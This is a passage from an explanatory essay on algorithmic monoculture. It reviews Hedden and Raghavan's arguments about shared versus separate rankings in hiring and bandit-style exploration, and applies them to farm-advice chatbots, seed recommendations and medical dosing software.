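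Robert Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that free choice can at most halve the total value of the people hired also has a condition. For any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind. A ranking with a consistent bias against some group could violate this. If it could put two candidates in the wrong order up to twice as often as in the right one, the guarantee weakens from half the value to a fifth. With no limit on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

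### A fixed number of jobs

In a later paper, Raghavan and Brian Hedden are much less worried about shared algorithms. They start with the fear that one algorithm will shut some people out of work altogether. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the firms choose. When firms share a ranking, the second firm may hire someone the first passed over because that person is next on the list. With three candidates, two firms and no information about the rankings, candidate C misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones, which is one-third either way.

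They also doubt that a single algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole group. A shared ranking leaves a group of ten jobless only if it puts all ten at the bottom. With 90 separate rankings, people can be left out even if no firm ranked them last. If every firm ranked the same candidate second and each had a different favourite, that candidate would get no job. Which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are. A shared algorithm makes bias easier to find. In the pymetrics study, for example, one company held comparable records for 156 employers.

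Even if the number of jobs is fixed, so that a person rejected everywhere loses a place to someone else, the pymetrics findings raise the concern that the same people may keep losing. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its ranking as people gain experience and qualifications. They say the objection that applicants could not improve their chances assumes a caricature of an algorithm, one that considers only features people cannot change. Reusing game results for 330 days comes fairly close to that caricature, because neither a new qualification nor more practice would have improved an applicant's results during that time.

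### Combining many rankings into one

Hedden and Raghavan's other main reply is that a single system can use all the information the separate ones have. This is why a shared average of the firms' estimates picked the best people in their hiring simulations. Each candidate's true quality came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each firm's estimate of it had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. For every number of firms, separate estimates did almost as well as the average, and a single shared estimate did worse than both.

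Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.1. Separate firms have the same information between them, but each decision uses only one estimate. They still do well because a good candidate whom one firm underrates has other chances. But a poor candidate can also be hired if just one firm greatly overrates them. Hedden and Raghavan cite proofs that a large number of separate firms will hire almost only the best people if very large errors are rare enough, but will do no better than chance if such errors are common.

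In the example with A, B and C, the firms could average each candidate's position in the shared ranking and in both private ones. C would always come last, so the firms would hire A and B and again gain 14.

Combining rankings is cheap when they all use the same data, as the Moroccan fertiliser models do, but it may add little. The vendor could easily have averaged all its models' scores for an applicant, but that would not have removed any error that came from how the applicant played that day. Combining rankings based on different information is more useful, but somebody has to pay for the extra interviews or tests.

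Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to provide some of that information, but a firm does not always benefit from looking for it. In the example, a firm that returned to its own interviewers while its rival kept the shared ranking would get 5.5 instead of 6.

### Options that nobody tries

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it explores too little. If everyone follows one adviser, an option that did badly by chance in its first few trials may never be tried again.

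They study this with a bandit model, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each user picks the machine with the better record so far, and nobody tries the other machine just to gather information for later users. With one adviser, every user sees all the earlier results. With several advisers, users are split into groups and see only their own group's earlier results. At the end, an observer with all the data judges which machine is better.

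Hedden and Raghavan prove that, after enough users, the observer is more likely to fail with one adviser than with several. Each group eventually settles on one machine. If some groups settle on each machine, the observer gets plenty of evidence about both, so in the long run the observer fails only if every group has settled on the worse one. If each of k groups has a chance w of settling on the worse machine, given the data they all started with, the chance of failure is at most wᵏ, compared with w for a single adviser.

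The same can happen with seed. Suppose the usual maize variety is known from long records to succeed in half of all trials. A new variety would succeed in 70%. An agency recommends the new variety until its failures outnumber its successes, then drops it for good. The chance that the agency ever drops it is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. If four agencies keep separate records, the chance that all four drop the better variety is about 3%.

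However, the four agencies need separate evidence from the start. If they all rely on the same first trial, a failure makes them all drop the variety at once. That trial fails 30% of the time, so the total chance that all four drop it is about 30%, and four agencies are only slightly safer than one.

The bandit model fits farm advice better than hiring, because any number of farmers can plant the same seed but two firms can't hire the same person. Some firms must therefore try candidates lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Separate rankings still did better than one ordinary shared ranking. But a shared ranking that combined all the firms' initial information led to much better hires than separate rankings did, and identified the best candidates about as well.

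An adviser can also deliberately recommend less-tested options to learn about them. One standard method ranks options by their estimated value plus a bonus, which is larger for options with less data. On farms, this would favour trials on rare soils and of unfamiliar crops, where pooled data are thinnest. In a study of one large company's hiring that Hedden and Raghavan cite, a method of this kind chose a more diverse set of candidates than methods that ranked them by estimated quality alone. But some users get advice that is probably worse for them so that others can learn. A farm agency could compensate such farmers for a bad harvest.

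Some exploration is unplanned. Hedden and Raghavan point out that large online platforms already experiment, and that a small number of people who ignore the advice or like taking risks can generate enough information for everyone. Many farmers ignore official advice, and many FarmerChat users try the chatbot's advice on a small plot first. But their experience helps others only if the results reach the adviser. In the bandit model they always do, but a farm chatbot may receive thousands of questions about maize and no reports of the harvests. Replacing it with several chatbots would not supply those reports.

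### Advice that everyone can follow at once

When the number of jobs is fixed, a mistake shared by all employers changes who is out of work but not how many people are. This reasoning does not apply to most farm advice. If a chatbot recommends the wrong herbicide to every sesame grower, they can all lose their crops without anyone else gaining one. Higher prices may help neighbours whose harvests survive, but they do little for those who asked the same chatbot.

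Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on limited places. They expect it to hold roughly for loans and university admissions, but not for film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor. Even there, they think competition would produce some variety, because people would stop watching ceremonies that only repeated the first one. Similarly, they think drug companies would avoid pursuing the same compound because only one could patent it.

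Farmers have a weaker incentive of this kind. If everyone plants onions, the price falls, which gives farmers a reason to plant something else, but they get no such reward for using an unusual fertiliser dose. Competition is therefore unlikely to correct a shared mistake about how to grow a crop, though it may keep too many farmers from growing the same one.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. Their argument should apply to donor organs, because a shared ranking of patients does not change how many organs there are. It should not apply to drug doses, because giving one patient the correct dose does not stop another from getting theirs. If many hospitals used the same dosing software, a mistake in it could harm patients at all of them. Patients with rare conditions would be at particular risk because there is less evidence about what they need.
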